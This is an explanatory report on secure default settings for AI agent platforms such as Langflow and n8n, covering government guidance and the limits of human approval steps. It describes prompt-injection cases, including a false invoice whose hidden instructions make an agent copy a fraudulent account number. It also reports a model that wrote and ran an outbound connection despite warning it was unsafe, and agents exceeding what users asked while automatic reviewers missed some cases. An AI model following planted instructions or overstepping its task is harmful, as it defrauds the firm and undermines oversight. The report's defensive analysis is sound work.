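The databases suggest that a builder should change the images in the same release as the software, as Langflow's developers did when they made login the default, because many operators of a self-hosted agent platform will only ever install it from an image. A builder can't control the images and tutorials that other people publish, but it can make servers harder to open by accident by requiring a password before they start, rather than relying on a line in a settings file. Even then, a tutorial may supply a password for its readers to paste, and thousands of servers will share it, as routers once did. Morag's search for leaked MongoDB logins returned 17,909 results, and at least half were valid.

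Redis also shows the value of limiting what an open server can do. Antirez expected some servers to stay exposed whatever he did, so he planned for Redis 6 to deny administrative commands to anyone who connected without a login. Redis 6 added user permissions in 2020, but its default user can still run every command, which kept existing programs working but left the danger in place. The equivalent on an agent platform would be to stop ordinary accounts from running code, so that a weak password exposes less.

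Accepting only local connections, the setting that helped MongoDB, suits agent platforms less well. A database doesn't need to accept connections from the public, but a maker may want an agent to start when a customer fills in a web form, and that message has to reach the platform from outside. An operator who opens the whole server to allow this also exposes the canvas and the stored passwords, unless the platform separates them from the part that receives outside messages.

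A break-in on an agent platform also does more harm than one on a database, because the attacker gets what is on the server and also working logins to other services, as happened on the Langflow decoys. Van Liebergen and colleagues traced only about $498,000 in payments to the database criminals over the whole period they studied, though they think the real total may be much higher. Nearly all the payments were of $1,000 or less, and a single working login to a firm's accounts could be worth more than that.

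The victims of the ransom wave found out because their data was gone and a ransom note was in its place. Someone who copies the office manager's passwords has no reason to leave a note, and the invoices still go through the next morning, so the office manager may not notice the theft.

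## What does official security guidance ask of a platform?

The database builders mostly changed their defaults after attackers had exploited the old ones. Since 2023, government cyber security agencies have been asking software makers to choose safe defaults before release, and several published advice on AI agents in 2026. The advice is not binding, but it is detailed enough to compare with what agent platforms do.

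### Safe settings at no extra charge

In April 2023, CISA and other agencies published guidance that asked software makers to take over much of the security work they had left to customers. That October, agencies in thirteen countries and a network of incident response teams in the Americas published a revised edition, CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. The agencies state that its principles also apply to AI software.

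Official security guidance calls a product secure by default if it withstands common attacks "out of the box without added charge". It compares security features to seatbelts, which come with every new car. Elasticsearch would not have qualified before 2019, because Elastic charged extra for password protection.

The agencies also want manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security, and to judge their work by how safe customers are in practice rather than by how much they invest. After a break-in, manufacturers sometimes point out that the customer had not switched on a feature or followed an instruction. The agencies want them to say instead whether the feature would have prevented the attack, and to consider turning it on by default at no extra charge. Microsoft did something close to this in 2021 when it changed the default in Power Apps portals.

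Many manufacturers ship products with permissive settings and a hardening guide that tells customers how to make the product safer. Langflow's advice to turn off automatic login was an example. The agencies object that customers may never find the guide or may lack the expertise to follow it, and that some guide writers don't know enough about attackers to give useful advice. A guide can also show attackers which features to try. Even a good guide leaves millions of customers to repeat work that the manufacturer could have done once.

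The agencies prefer that a product ship with safe settings and a "loosening guide" that explains in plain language what a customer risks by relaxing those settings. A guide for an agent platform might tell the office manager that, if the agent can run shell commands without approval, anyone who can email the firm may be able to run commands on its server. The manager would have a reason to read the guide, because the safe setting would be blocking something they wanted the agent to do.

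Warnings have limits, though. The Stack Overflow answer about Jupyter Notebook was a kind of loosening guide, and some readers presumably made the change despite its warning. The agencies want a customer's senior executives to weigh such risks, but in a twelve-person firm the owner would have to do it, probably after consulting the office manager.

Manufacturers should therefore also build reminders into the product, like a car's seatbelt chime, and repeat them for as long as a setting is unsafe. The agencies admit that people would ignore the alerts if there were too many. They also recommend field tests, in which a manufacturer watches how customers set up its product. Such a test might have shown Langflow's developers that people were putting prototypes on public servers.

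The agencies tell manufacturers to remove insecure features even if this breaks customers' existing setups. Langflow's developers instead left automatic login on to spare existing users a change. Microsoft's control over maker credentials is a harder case, because turning it on for everyone would have stopped many working agents. The agencies ask manufacturers to consult customers about such effects, but do not say how much disruption is too much. They also concede that smaller manufacturers, probably including some builders of open-source platforms, may struggle with many of the suggestions.

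### A pledge and a list of bad practices

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* turned part of this guidance into seven goals. CISA says 68 companies signed the pledge at its launch in May 2024. Signatories promise a good-faith effort over the following year to increase the use of multi-factor login (a password plus another proof of identity), reduce default passwords, eliminate classes of bugs and make updates easier to install. The other goals cover handling reports of flaws, recording flaws accurately in public and giving customers the logs they need to detect a break-in.

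Each company decides how to meet the pledge's goals and may start with only some of its products. The pledge covers both self-hosted and online business software, so builders of either kind of agent platform could sign. CISA's password suggestions also apply to copies already in use, which a company can move to something safer through updates or campaigns. Langflow's version 1.13 did not meet that suggestion for operators with old settings files.

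CISA and the FBI were blunter in *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), which they revised after receiving 78 public comments. They call the listed practices dangerous in software that serves critical infrastructure, and urge all other software makers to avoid them too. One is shipping every copy of a product with the same default password and not requiring anyone to change it at set-up. Langflow's old "langflow" password fits that description. Automatic login does not, because it involves no password, but it would fail a different item, which calls for multi-factor login to be on by default for administrators.

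The list fits agents less well on command injection, where a product puts a user's input straight into a system command. The two agencies exempt software meant to let users run commands, such as a terminal program. Langflow's code blocks and an agent's shell tool seem to qualify, since the builder put them there for users. But when an agent obeys a malicious email, the command comes from a stranger the builder never meant to give a shell, so the reason for the exemption no longer applies. MITRE's classification of the Copilot Studio form attack as command injection supports this reading.

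### What changed after companies signed

The pledge had grown to some 300 signatory companies by April 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who had helped lead the programme behind it, resigned that month, during the Trump administration's cuts to CISA. Cybersecurity Dive quoted CISA's acting director as saying that the agency remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve". CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a bulletin from that December, still listed Secure by Design among the agency's initiatives. By October 2026 CISA was still recovering from major workforce cuts, according to Geller's *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (2026).

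The federal government also gave up some of its influence as a buyer. Federal agencies had used a CISA form on which software suppliers attested to their secure development practices. Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* reports that in January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the mandate behind the form, calling its processes unproven and burdensome.

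There is little evidence that signing the pledge changed what companies do. CISA neither enforces the pledge nor verifies that companies keep it. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects the signatories' own accounts without endorsing them, and public reports vary in depth, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*. Microsoft, for example, reported in April 2025 that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on high-priority security work for 11 months. The 2023 guidance asked manufacturers to measure how much safer their customers are, which a count of engineers doesn't do.

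*CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) describes a review that CISA published in August 2026. The article reports that 41.5% of the entries in the agency's catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have been among MITRE's 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. CISA blamed the persistence of these flaws on company culture and weak adoption of its principles. The catalogue covers both signatories and other companies, and includes products released long before the pledge, so the figure can't show whether signatories did better than the rest.

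Lord and Zabierek, who had helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign CISA's Secure by Design pledge, started a nonprofit in November 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) argue that telling operators to update faster and apply hardening guides "can't keep pace" because the industry rewards speed to market over safety. They plan to measure the state of software security and work on market forces and policy, so they evidently don't expect promises alone to be enough. They were also asking for donations, which gives them a reason to stress how much is left to do.

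### Advice written for agents

On 1 May 2026 six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Its general advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. An agent with an administrator's login to a firm's accounts goes against that advice, yet bookkeeping is the sort of task people want these platforms to do.

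The agencies sort the risks into five groups:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs.
- Design and configuration risks come from choices made at set-up, such as checking an agent's permissions only when it starts.
- Behaviour risks include agents that pursue a goal in a way nobody intended, and agents that follow an attacker's instructions.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, through which one failure can spread.
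- Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace which component or decision caused an action.

The agencies illustrate the first group with an organisation that lets an agent approve purchases and gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything.

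A note at the head of each part of the practical advice names its main audience:

| Part | Main audience | Requests that bear on a platform's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs; build in points where a person must approve |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Log what agents do by default; restrict them to approved tools; stop them from changing their own permissions |
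| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Make agents stop and ask when unsure; isolate them; widen their access in stages |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Issue credentials for sensitive actions only when needed; require approval for high-impact actions; monitor everything |

The agencies address their design, deployment and operation advice to both vendors and the organisations that adopt agents. They suggest that vendors and operators consult the design advice when they choose an agent, and that developers read the deployment and operation advice to make sure their products can support it. They direct only the broad warnings, such as keeping to low-risk tasks, specifically at adopting organisations.

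This division of labour suits a company whose programmers build its agents. On a no-code platform, the platform builder is clearly a vendor, but the office manager chooses the agent's goals, triggers and tools, and so does much of what the agencies expect of a developer. The agencies ask developers to give every agent a cryptographic identity with its own keys. The manager can do this only if the platform offers it, and will do it reliably only if it is automatic. The platform builder therefore has to take over much of what the agencies ask of developers if it is to get done at all. The request for separate identities is also a reason to avoid maker credentials.

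The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. Their examples of actions where a mistake would have serious consequences are system resets, the deletion of critical records and network egress (traffic leaving the organisation's network). Requiring approval for all egress would stop an agent with a browser at nearly every page it opened, so builders would still have to work out which connections are sensitive.

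Under the heading "Secure by default", the agencies ask that an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain, and keep working in part if some functions fail, whereas the 2023 guidance was about shipped settings. Referring uncertain cases to a person makes sense for an ambiguous invoice, but it is weak protection against prompt injection, because a model that accepts a planted instruction may show no uncertainty. The agencies note that developers typically train language models to produce answers people rate highly, rather than to recognise the limits of their knowledge. A fixed rule that every payment needs approval doesn't depend on the model detecting a problem.

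### Codes and lists from other bodies

The six agencies consider the standards for agent security immature, and they list several documents by other bodies as further reading. The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is voluntary. ETSI, which also wrote the European standard on device passwords, based EN 304 223 on it. EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. A European standard is not binding by itself, but legislators and customers can refer to it, as the European Commission did with the standards for radio equipment.

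OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has published a top ten for agentic applications. Its older list for low-code and no-code development is closer to the office manager's situation. The first entry on that older list, account impersonation, is the problem with maker credentials, so specialists had described the problem before these platforms had agents.

Singapore's government wrote its voluntary January 2026 framework for agentic AI mainly for organisations that deploy agents, and asks them to limit an agent's tools and data in advance. That same month, NIST, the US standards agency, was still asking the public how to secure agents.

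The documents that CISA wrote or co-wrote compare as follows:

| Document | Whom it addresses | What it covers on defaults | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure-by-design guidance, 2023 | Software makers, with a short part for customers | Shipped settings in general | No |
| Pledge, 2024 | Makers of business software who sign | Mainly passwords and multi-factor login | No |
| Bad practices, 2025 | Makers of software, above all for critical infrastructure | Passwords and administrators' logins | No |
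| Agent guidance, 2026 | Developers, vendors and operators | Mainly logging and what agents do when unsure | No |

### Is voluntary guidance worth anything?

Sceptics reasonably point out that companies face no penalty for ignoring the pledge and that the same kinds of flaw keep coming back. "Secure by default" can also look too vague to test, since CISA's definition depends on which attacks count as prevalent, and signatories choose how to show progress.

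But parts of the guidance are easy to test. An inspector could install a platform and find out in minutes whether it asks for a password, whether two copies share the same password, and whether administrators need multi-factor login. OpenSSF (2024), a foundation for open-source security, told CISA that one of its participants had proposed making insecure defaults a general category in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, so that people could report them as vulnerabilities. IBM later gave Langflow's automatic login a public vulnerability number, so at least a glaring case can be handled through the same system as a bug. It is much harder to test whether an agent with a shell and a browser asks for approval at the right moments, and the agencies leave most of that judgement to designers and operators.

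Guidance can also matter in court, even though nobody enforces it. Someone suing a company for negligence must generally show that it took less care than a reasonable company would have. Published advice from several governments helps show that the company should have known of the danger and that a practical remedy existed, though a judge need not treat it as decisive. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 2016, when it judged a router owner by the market standard.

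Some observers also expected the documents to lead to new liability rules. Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) described the voluntary principles as a step towards making manufacturers liable for flaws. Livesay's *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* (2025) reported that stakeholders viewed the list of bad practices similarly.

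Signing the pledge may itself create a legal risk. The FTC's surviving claims against D-Link rested on what the company had told buyers, and a public pledge is also a statement that buyers may rely on. But signatories promised only a good-faith effort, so a regulator would have trouble proving that a company had broken the pledge.

A platform builder could also answer that, according to CISA, the 2023 guidance is not automatically a regulatory document and the list of bad practices imposes no requirement. The agent guidance could help the builder, because its advice on limiting an agent's access is meant for operators as well as vendors. If a firm had given its agent an administrator's login to the accounts, the builder could point out that six government agencies had advised against it.

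## Which settings should a platform ship with, and what do they cost?

The agencies ask platform builders to ship safe settings but name few specific ones. The table lists twelve for an agent platform. Nearly every one will stop someone's agent from working, and users who can't find a way to loosen a setting slightly may remove it altogether, as some did with Jupyter Notebook's password. The last column therefore describes a good way to loosen each setting, though not every platform offers these options.

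| Default | Safe setting | Harm it prevents | What it breaks | How to loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Only the same machine can connect | Strangers reach the canvas | Colleagues' access, web forms, many container set-ups | Open one named address, once a password exists |
| Login | Required | Anonymous visitors take over | Instant trials, old scripts that connect without a key | Skip it only on a copy that nobody else can reach |
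| First password | None shipped; the owner sets one before the start | One known password opens every copy | Installation by script | Let the script supply a private password |
| Shell and files | Shell off; files confined to one folder | Planted commands run on the server | Scripts, video conversion | Allow one block in one workflow, or add one folder |
| Makers' code | Runs in isolation, without the server's secrets | Code reads stored keys | Code that relied on those secrets | Pass in single named values |
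| Stored logins | Fewest rights, short life | A stolen login opens everything for months | Quick set-up; runs fail if renewal lapses | Add one permission at a time |
| Shared agents | Each user signs in | Colleagues borrow the maker's access | Scheduled and email-triggered runs | Use a service account with few rights |
| Outgoing data | Only listed addresses and recipients | Planted instructions send data out | Open-ended browsing | Add an address |
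| Approval | Required before actions that nobody can undo | Payments, deletions, leaks | Unattended runs wait for a person | Exempt small or routine cases |
| Publishing | Separate from saving | Half-finished changes go live | Quick fixes take another click | Publish straight after saving |
| Logging | On, with secrets removed | Nobody can trace an action | Storage, some privacy | Keep logs for less time |
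| Updates | Security fixes install themselves | Attackers use known flaws | An agent sometimes fails overnight | Postpone for a fixed time |

### Keeping strangers off the canvas

The defaults for network access, login and first password determine who can open the canvas. An operator usually deals with them only once, at installation, so secure defaults add little work, and Langflow's history shows how much damage can result without them. Attackers were still looking for unprotected servers in November 2026. *Attackers exploit critical Node-RED flaw* (Markovic, 2026) described attacks on such servers running Node-RED, an older low-code tool for connecting devices and services. The attackers installed a bot and webshells, small programs that let them return later through the web.

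Local-only access is inconvenient when an agent has to receive outside requests, for example when a customer submits a form. Developers testing such an agent on a laptop could once use an n8n start-up option that gave their copy a temporary public address. Version 2.0 removed that option, and the documentation refers developers to separate services such as ngrok. A developer can still expose a laptop, but has to do so deliberately.

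A required password is awkward for firms that install software by script, since nobody is there to choose one. The script can supply it. n8n supports this by reading the owner's account details from the installation settings when it first starts, but only on its Enterprise plan.

On a hosted platform the builder looks after all of this, and the customer only decides who gets an account.

### What n8n changed in version 2.0

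n8n released version 2.0 as a beta on 8 December 2025 and as a stable version a week later. Its developers follow a numbering convention under which any change that might break a user's workflow has to wait for a new major version. n8n said in its announcement that it had been collecting such changes, including security ones, since version 1.0 in July 2023. A rule meant to spare users unpleasant surprises had therefore also kept them on looser settings, in some cases for more than two years. The company now plans one or two major versions a year.

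The theme of the release was "secure by default", and n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes* lists what that meant:

- n8n switched off two blocks. ExecuteCommand runs shell commands on the machine that hosts n8n, and LocalFileTrigger starts a workflow when a file there changes.
- Code that makers write in a Code block now runs in a task runner, a separate process with limited access to the rest of n8n.
- That code can no longer read environment variables, the settings that a program receives when it starts. Operators often keep passwords and keys there.
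- The blocks that read and write files can use only one folder, named .n8n-files.

There were smaller changes too. For example, only the owner of n8n's configuration file can now read it.

The isolation is weaker than it could be. For additional security, n8n recommends an "external" mode, in which the task runner has its own container. Makers who write Python must use that mode, but it is optional for JavaScript. This was probably a compromise, because the external mode requires installing and maintaining a second container.

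The documentation explains how to reverse each of these changes, though some of the reversals are better designed than others. An operator who needs another folder can allow that folder without opening the rest of the disk. The block on environment variables is all or nothing, so allowing a workflow to read one harmless value also gives it access to every key. The setting that removes the task runner's protections has "insecure" in its name, and n8n advises against using it in production. The name is a crude form of the "loosening guide" that CISA and its partners recommend, but it does put a warning in the line the operator pastes.

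### The users who asked for the shell back

Complaints followed on n8n's user forum. In a thread titled *Execute Command Node has removed*, a user who had just upgraded wrote that several automations had stopped working without the block, which they had used to run scripts on the server and process media with FFmpeg, a program for converting audio and video. In *Unable to re-enable Execute Command node in n8n 2.0*, another user tried unsuccessfully to restore the block using the wrong variable. A third user's workflows had run on version 1 but could no longer go live.

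All three threads and the documentation give the same answer, which is to set a variable called NODES_EXCLUDE to "[]". The variable lists the blocks that n8n keeps switched off, so an empty list switches on everything. Somebody who only wants to convert videos also gets the file trigger. The third user, in *Cannot publish/activate workflow*, had asked for the shell block alone. The reply gave the empty list first, which most people in a hurry will copy because it works, and then a narrower version that keeps the file trigger off.

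The variable also applies to the whole server, so every maker with an account gets shell access, whether or not they asked for it. Because the operator's list of disabled blocks replaces n8n's own, any dangerous block that n8n later adds to its list would presumably stay on for these operators.

One user wanted a simple "Babysitter Mode" switch in the settings, but conceded that having to change a variable instead had some value, because anyone who knows enough to change it, or to have an AI coding agent change it, has shown that they know the risk. That is reasonable for people who change the variable themselves, but not for people who use a coding agent, because the office manager could ask one to "make the shell block work again" without ever learning why it was off.

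A better override would apply to one workflow, explain in plain language what an attacker could do with it, and expire unless renewed. n8n has since built part of this. According to its *Changelog*, since October 2026 administrators have been able to allow or forbid individual blocks for the whole server or for one project, and n8n refuses to run a workflow that uses a forbidden block. But only Enterprise customers get this feature. Firms on the free version still have the server-wide variable, and firms that can't afford the Enterprise plan are the least likely to have somebody who understands it.

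Forum threads show real demand for turning the shell back on, mostly from people who wanted something ordinary, but they don't show how many operators turned it back on.

### Which flaws these defaults would have stopped

The flaws that researchers found in n8n around the time of the release allow a rough test of the new defaults, which would have stopped the attacks that depended on a feature n8n had now switched off or replaced. In October 2025, *GHSA-365g-vjw2-grx8* (2025), an entry in GitLab's database of flaws, listed the shell block itself as a vulnerability, rated 8.8 out of 10, because anybody with an account could use it to run commands on the host machine. The block was working as intended, and the entry offered no fix. Version 2.0 fixed the problem by switching the block off by default, though operators can switch it back on. n8n's hosted service was never affected.

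Another flaw, nicknamed N8scape, let users who could edit workflows break out of the restricted environment in which n8n ran Python. Rapid7's *n8n:CVE-2025-68668* (2025) lists version 2.0 as the fix, because that version replaced the old Python component.

The defaults would not have helped with several other flaws. Makers can type short formulas, called expressions, into the fields of most blocks, and a carefully written one could run system commands. n8n corrected this flaw in December 2025, and NVD's *CVE-2025-68613*, the US government's record of it, notes that CISA has listed it as exploited. In February 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that a new expression got around the correction. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* (2026) warned that the new flaw affected every release before 2.5.2 in the new series. Operators who had accepted all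 the safe defaults were still vulnerable, because expressions could reach the shell even with the shell block switched off.

A bulletin from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists more flaws from the same period in the blocks for Git (a system for tracking versions of code), remote logins and merging data. Some releases of version 2 had these flaws too, even though 2.0 had also tightened the Git block.

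The worst flaw, known as Ni8mare, could be exploited without an account. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21858* (2026) explains that outsiders could read files on the server through certain form-based workflows. The new one-folder rule would probably not have stopped this, because it governs the blocks that handle files and the fault lay in how n8n handled incoming form requests. n8n had already fixed the flaw in version 1.121.0, before 2.0, but Censys still found 26,512 exposed machines running older versions after the flaw became public. Automatic security updates would have helped those operators more than anything on the 2.0 list.

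An attacker needed an account to exploit the shell block, N8scape or the second expression flaw, so requiring a login limited these attacks to insiders and people with stolen passwords. Builders could reduce the risk further by letting new accounts use agents but not edit workflows.

### Narrower logins and fewer destinations

Stored logins do the least harm when they have few permissions and expire soon. n8n's older method of connecting to GitHub uses a personal access token, which is tied to one employee and often covers everything that employee can reach. Since June 2026, a maker can instead register an app, give it only the permissions it needs, such as reading proposed changes, and let n8n renew its short-lived tokens automatically. The agent's actions then appear in the records under the app's name, and the agent keeps working after the employee leaves. Set-up takes longer, though,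 and most office managers could not finish it alone.

n8n's newer agents offer an easier way to the same end. A maker can give an agent a finished workflow as a tool. The workflow holds the login and performs one fixed task, such as adding a note to a customer's record, so the agent never gets general access to the customer database.

Shared agents should use the identity of the person talking to them, as Copilot Studio's do by default. In October 2026, n8n made a related change to how colleagues share workflows. Every run now acts as a particular person and can use only the logins that person is allowed to use. Some users will find the run and publish buttons greyed out, with a note identifying the owner of the login that is blocking them.

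Limits on outgoing data are the hardest of these defaults to choose, but they are necessary because the model can't be relied on to withhold data. When Eykholt and colleagues tested a platform for building agents, they asked the model for code that would connect the server to a machine they controlled. The model's output warned that the code might be unsafe, but the model still wrote and ran it. The connection succeeded because nothing in the platform restricted outgoing connections.

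*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that works outside the model, checking every tool call against rules about the tool, its inputs and the destination address. It then allows the call, refuses it or sends it to a person. An administrator can set the rules by filling in on-screen forms, but someone must first add about ten lines of code to the agent. On a no-code platform, that job would fall to the platform builder.

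n8n has a block list for destinations, which covers private networks and the internal address from which cloud servers fetch their settings. The version 3.0 release of October 2026 made the list longer, though it only takes effect where the protection is on. The list keeps an agent from probing the firm's own systems. It does not stop the agent from sending the firm's invoices to a stranger's website, because an ordinary public address isn't on it. For that, a platform has to begin with nothing allowed and let the maker add addresses, and an agent that browses freely will then fail constantly.

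### How often people simply approve

Many designs rely on an approval step as the last protection, and the evidence on it is discouraging. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Since most commands are harmless, that figure alone proves little, so Anthropic ran an experiment.

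Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through, it replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command came early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had something to promote, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands.

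Smaller studies by other researchers broadly agree. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users of AI agents before an experiment and reports that only three read permission requests carefully, while 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request had not made clear what would happen. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and skipping review altogether under deadline pressure.

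People do read some requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them before starting work. Many probably wanted the job done differently rather than saw a danger, but they had clearly read the plan. A plan tells the user in ordinary words what the agent intends to do, while a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine and doesn't show the instructions inside the file, which could do anything.

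Builders should therefore ask users for approval rarely, and in terms they can judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that let an agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do no lasting harm, and interrupt the user only when an action would cross the boundary. An agent platform could draw that boundary at actions nobody can undo. A draft entry in the accounts can be deleted, so it needs no approval, but a payment, a permanent deletion, a change to a supplier's bank details or an email to a new recipient does. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval requests show whether the user could reverse the action, and require stronger confirmation if they could not.

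By this standard, the default in ChatGPT's workspace agents is too broad for some jobs, because the agents ask before every change in a connected app. An office manager with 30 invoices a day would pass 50 requests on the second day. If the habit that Anthropic measured carries over from one day to the next, the manager would soon be approving almost anything. n8n's default asks too rarely, because its agents ask only before using tools that the maker has marked as sensitive. In its changelog, n8n advises makers to mark any tool that writes to their systems, but makers tend to overlook this kind of advice.

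Offering answers other than yes and no to approval requests also helps. In the *Options, Not Clicks* experiment, users could set a boundary, such as allowing the agent to email only addresses at one company. They chose a limited permission like this in 46.3% of cases, 3.5 times as often as with ordinary requests. When approval requests go to a manager through Slack, n8n can now restrict who may approve them and record who did.

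An automatic reviewer can handle the routine cases. Claude Code now uses one by default for most subscribers to check whether an action fits what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. Usually it had flagged the danger but had mistaken something the user said earlier for permission. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review when the stakes are high. Review is even harder for an agent that starts when an email arrives, because no user is present and the reviewer can compare an action only with the maker's standing instructions.

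### Publishing, logs and updates

In version 1 of n8n, saving a change to a running workflow made it live at once. Since version 2.0, saving keeps the change as a draft until the maker presses a separate Publish button. Makers who forget to publish will think they have fixed something when they haven't. But the separate step lets the platform check a workflow before anyone depends on it. n8n now refuses to publish a workflow that relies on a colleague's login the maker isn't allowed to use.

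Logs should be on by default and should show which tool the agent used, whose login it used and who approved the action. But carelessly written logs can expose secrets. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent, and confirmed problems in 520. Messages printed for debugging caused 73.5% of the faults that developers had introduced by accident. Many agent systems feed printed text back to the model, so a password printed in a debugging message can reappear in a chat.

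Platforms should strip secrets before they write a log. n8n can hide sensitive data from past runs until an authorised person asks to see it, and it records each request, but it sells this feature only with the Enterprise plan. CISA and its partners define secure by default as protection at no extra charge, so n8n does not meet their definition on this point.

Updates are easy for a hosted service. On a self-hosted copy, an automatic update can break an agent overnight, and the operator may not know why. Builders can reduce that risk by releasing security fixes separately from other changes. n8n promised fixes for version 1 for three months after the 2.0 release, and evidently continued longer, because the changelog mentions a version 1 release alongside changes from the summer of 2026. Such fixes let operators close known holes without adopting the new defaults, but they also give operators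 a reason to delay adopting them.

### What to do about installations that already exist

A new default protects new users at once. A builder can force the change on existing installations, warn their operators about it, or exempt (grandfather) those installations. Exemptions worked poorly for the databases, where old settings lasted for years.

n8n has used all of these methods. It forced the shell change on everyone who upgraded, and workflows that used the block stopped working. To soften this, it built a migration report that lists the affected workflows before an upgrade and ranks the problems by severity. By October 2026, administrators could email the owners of affected workflows from the report or mark a problem as one they won't fix, according to n8n's *Release notes*. Version 3.0 forces more changes. n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes* explains that add-on blocks which n8n has not verified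 stop loading, and that a workflow started by a Slack message stops until its owner supplies a secret that proves the message came from Slack.

n8n was gentler in May 2026, when it began to check that incoming messages from fourteen outside services were genuine. Connections that makers had already set up without the necessary secret go on working unchecked. Nobody's workflow broke, but anyone who can forge a message to one of those older connections still can.

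Anthropic handled old settings more carefully when it changed Claude Code. New sessions started in the new mode, users who had chosen a different default might be asked once whether to switch, and large organisations got time to review the change. Many users had earlier created broad rules, such as one that let the agent run any Python program. Anthropic suspended those rules while the new mode is on, because they would have bypassed the automatic reviewer, and kept the narrow ones. Langflow's developers took no such step with old settings files when they changed the login default.

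How a builder should change a default on existing installations depends on who is exposed and how long the repair takes. An open login endangers the operator, its customers and strangers, and setting a password takes minutes, so a builder should force that change in the next security update. Switching off shell access can stop a firm's daily work, and rebuilding a workflow may take days, so it is fairer to warn users of a fixed date before making the change. Exemptions make sense for smaller risks if they end on a known date. Otherwise the builder has to support two sets of rules indefinitely, and the riskier set applies to the installations that get the least attention.

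### The office manager's agent with every default safe

Suppose the firm now installs a platform that ships with all twelve defaults, and the office manager rebuilds the invoice agent. The agent checks the mailbox itself, so nobody outside needs to reach the server, and the firm loses little from local-only access. The manager has to choose a password. The shell is off, but the agent only used it to rename and move files, and a file block limited to one folder can store each invoice under the right name. The stored login to the bookkeeping system can only post draft entries. Colleagues who ask about a payment sign in with their own accounts.

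The browser restriction is the main inconvenience, because the manager must add each new supplier's address before the agent can open a linked invoice.

These settings stop the stranger's break-in described at the start because the shell block is off, the server stores no administrator's login, and the agent's own login can't access bank details.

The stranger can still send a false invoice. It carries a real supplier's name, a plausible amount, and hidden instructions for the agent to file it as a repeat of last month's order and copy a new account number into the payment note. The agent reads the email and posts a draft entry, as it is supposed to. The entry can be deleted, so no approval request appears. The log records everything correctly. On Friday the manager goes through 30 similar-looking drafts and pays them all, sending the money for the false invoice to the account in its note.

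Before there were agents, false invoices sometimes fooled the clerks who typed them in. When an agent replaces the clerk, its tidy draft may look more trustworthy than the email did. The manager or an automated workflow could catch the fraud by comparing each account number with the one on file for that supplier. But a platform can't ship with this check already set up, because its builder doesn't know where the firm keeps its list of suppliers or whether the list is right.

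## Does the law already require secure defaults?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require manufacturers of software and connected devices to ship them with secure default settings from 11 December 2027, and its duty to report attacks already applies. But the Act does not normally cover a platform that customers only use online, or one that volunteers give away. The EU's data protection and AI laws put most of their duties on the organisation that uses an agent. The United States and the United Kingdom have no general rule on software defaults.

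### What a manufacturer will have to do

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware whose normal or foreseeable use involves a connection to a device or network, which includes every agent platform. It requires products to "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration" and users to be able to reset them to their original state.

A manufacturer and a business customer can agree to depart from secure defaults for a tailor-made product. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before the rules, limit this exception to products fitted to a particular purpose for a particular business, where both sides have explicitly agreed to different terms. A consultancy that builds a platform for a single client could use it. Langflow's developers could not, because everybody downloads the same software, and a clause in their standard terms would not change that.

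EU legislators did not define "secure by default", but other requirements in the same list help clarify the term. A product must keep out unauthorised users, for instance with a login, and offer attackers as few ways in as possible. It must log relevant activity unless the user opts out. Where applicable, it must install security updates automatically unless the user switches that off, and where feasible the manufacturer must release those updates separately from new features. These rules cover the login, logging and update settings from the previous section fairly directly, but none mentions approval steps, lists of permitted destinations or whose login a shared agent should use.

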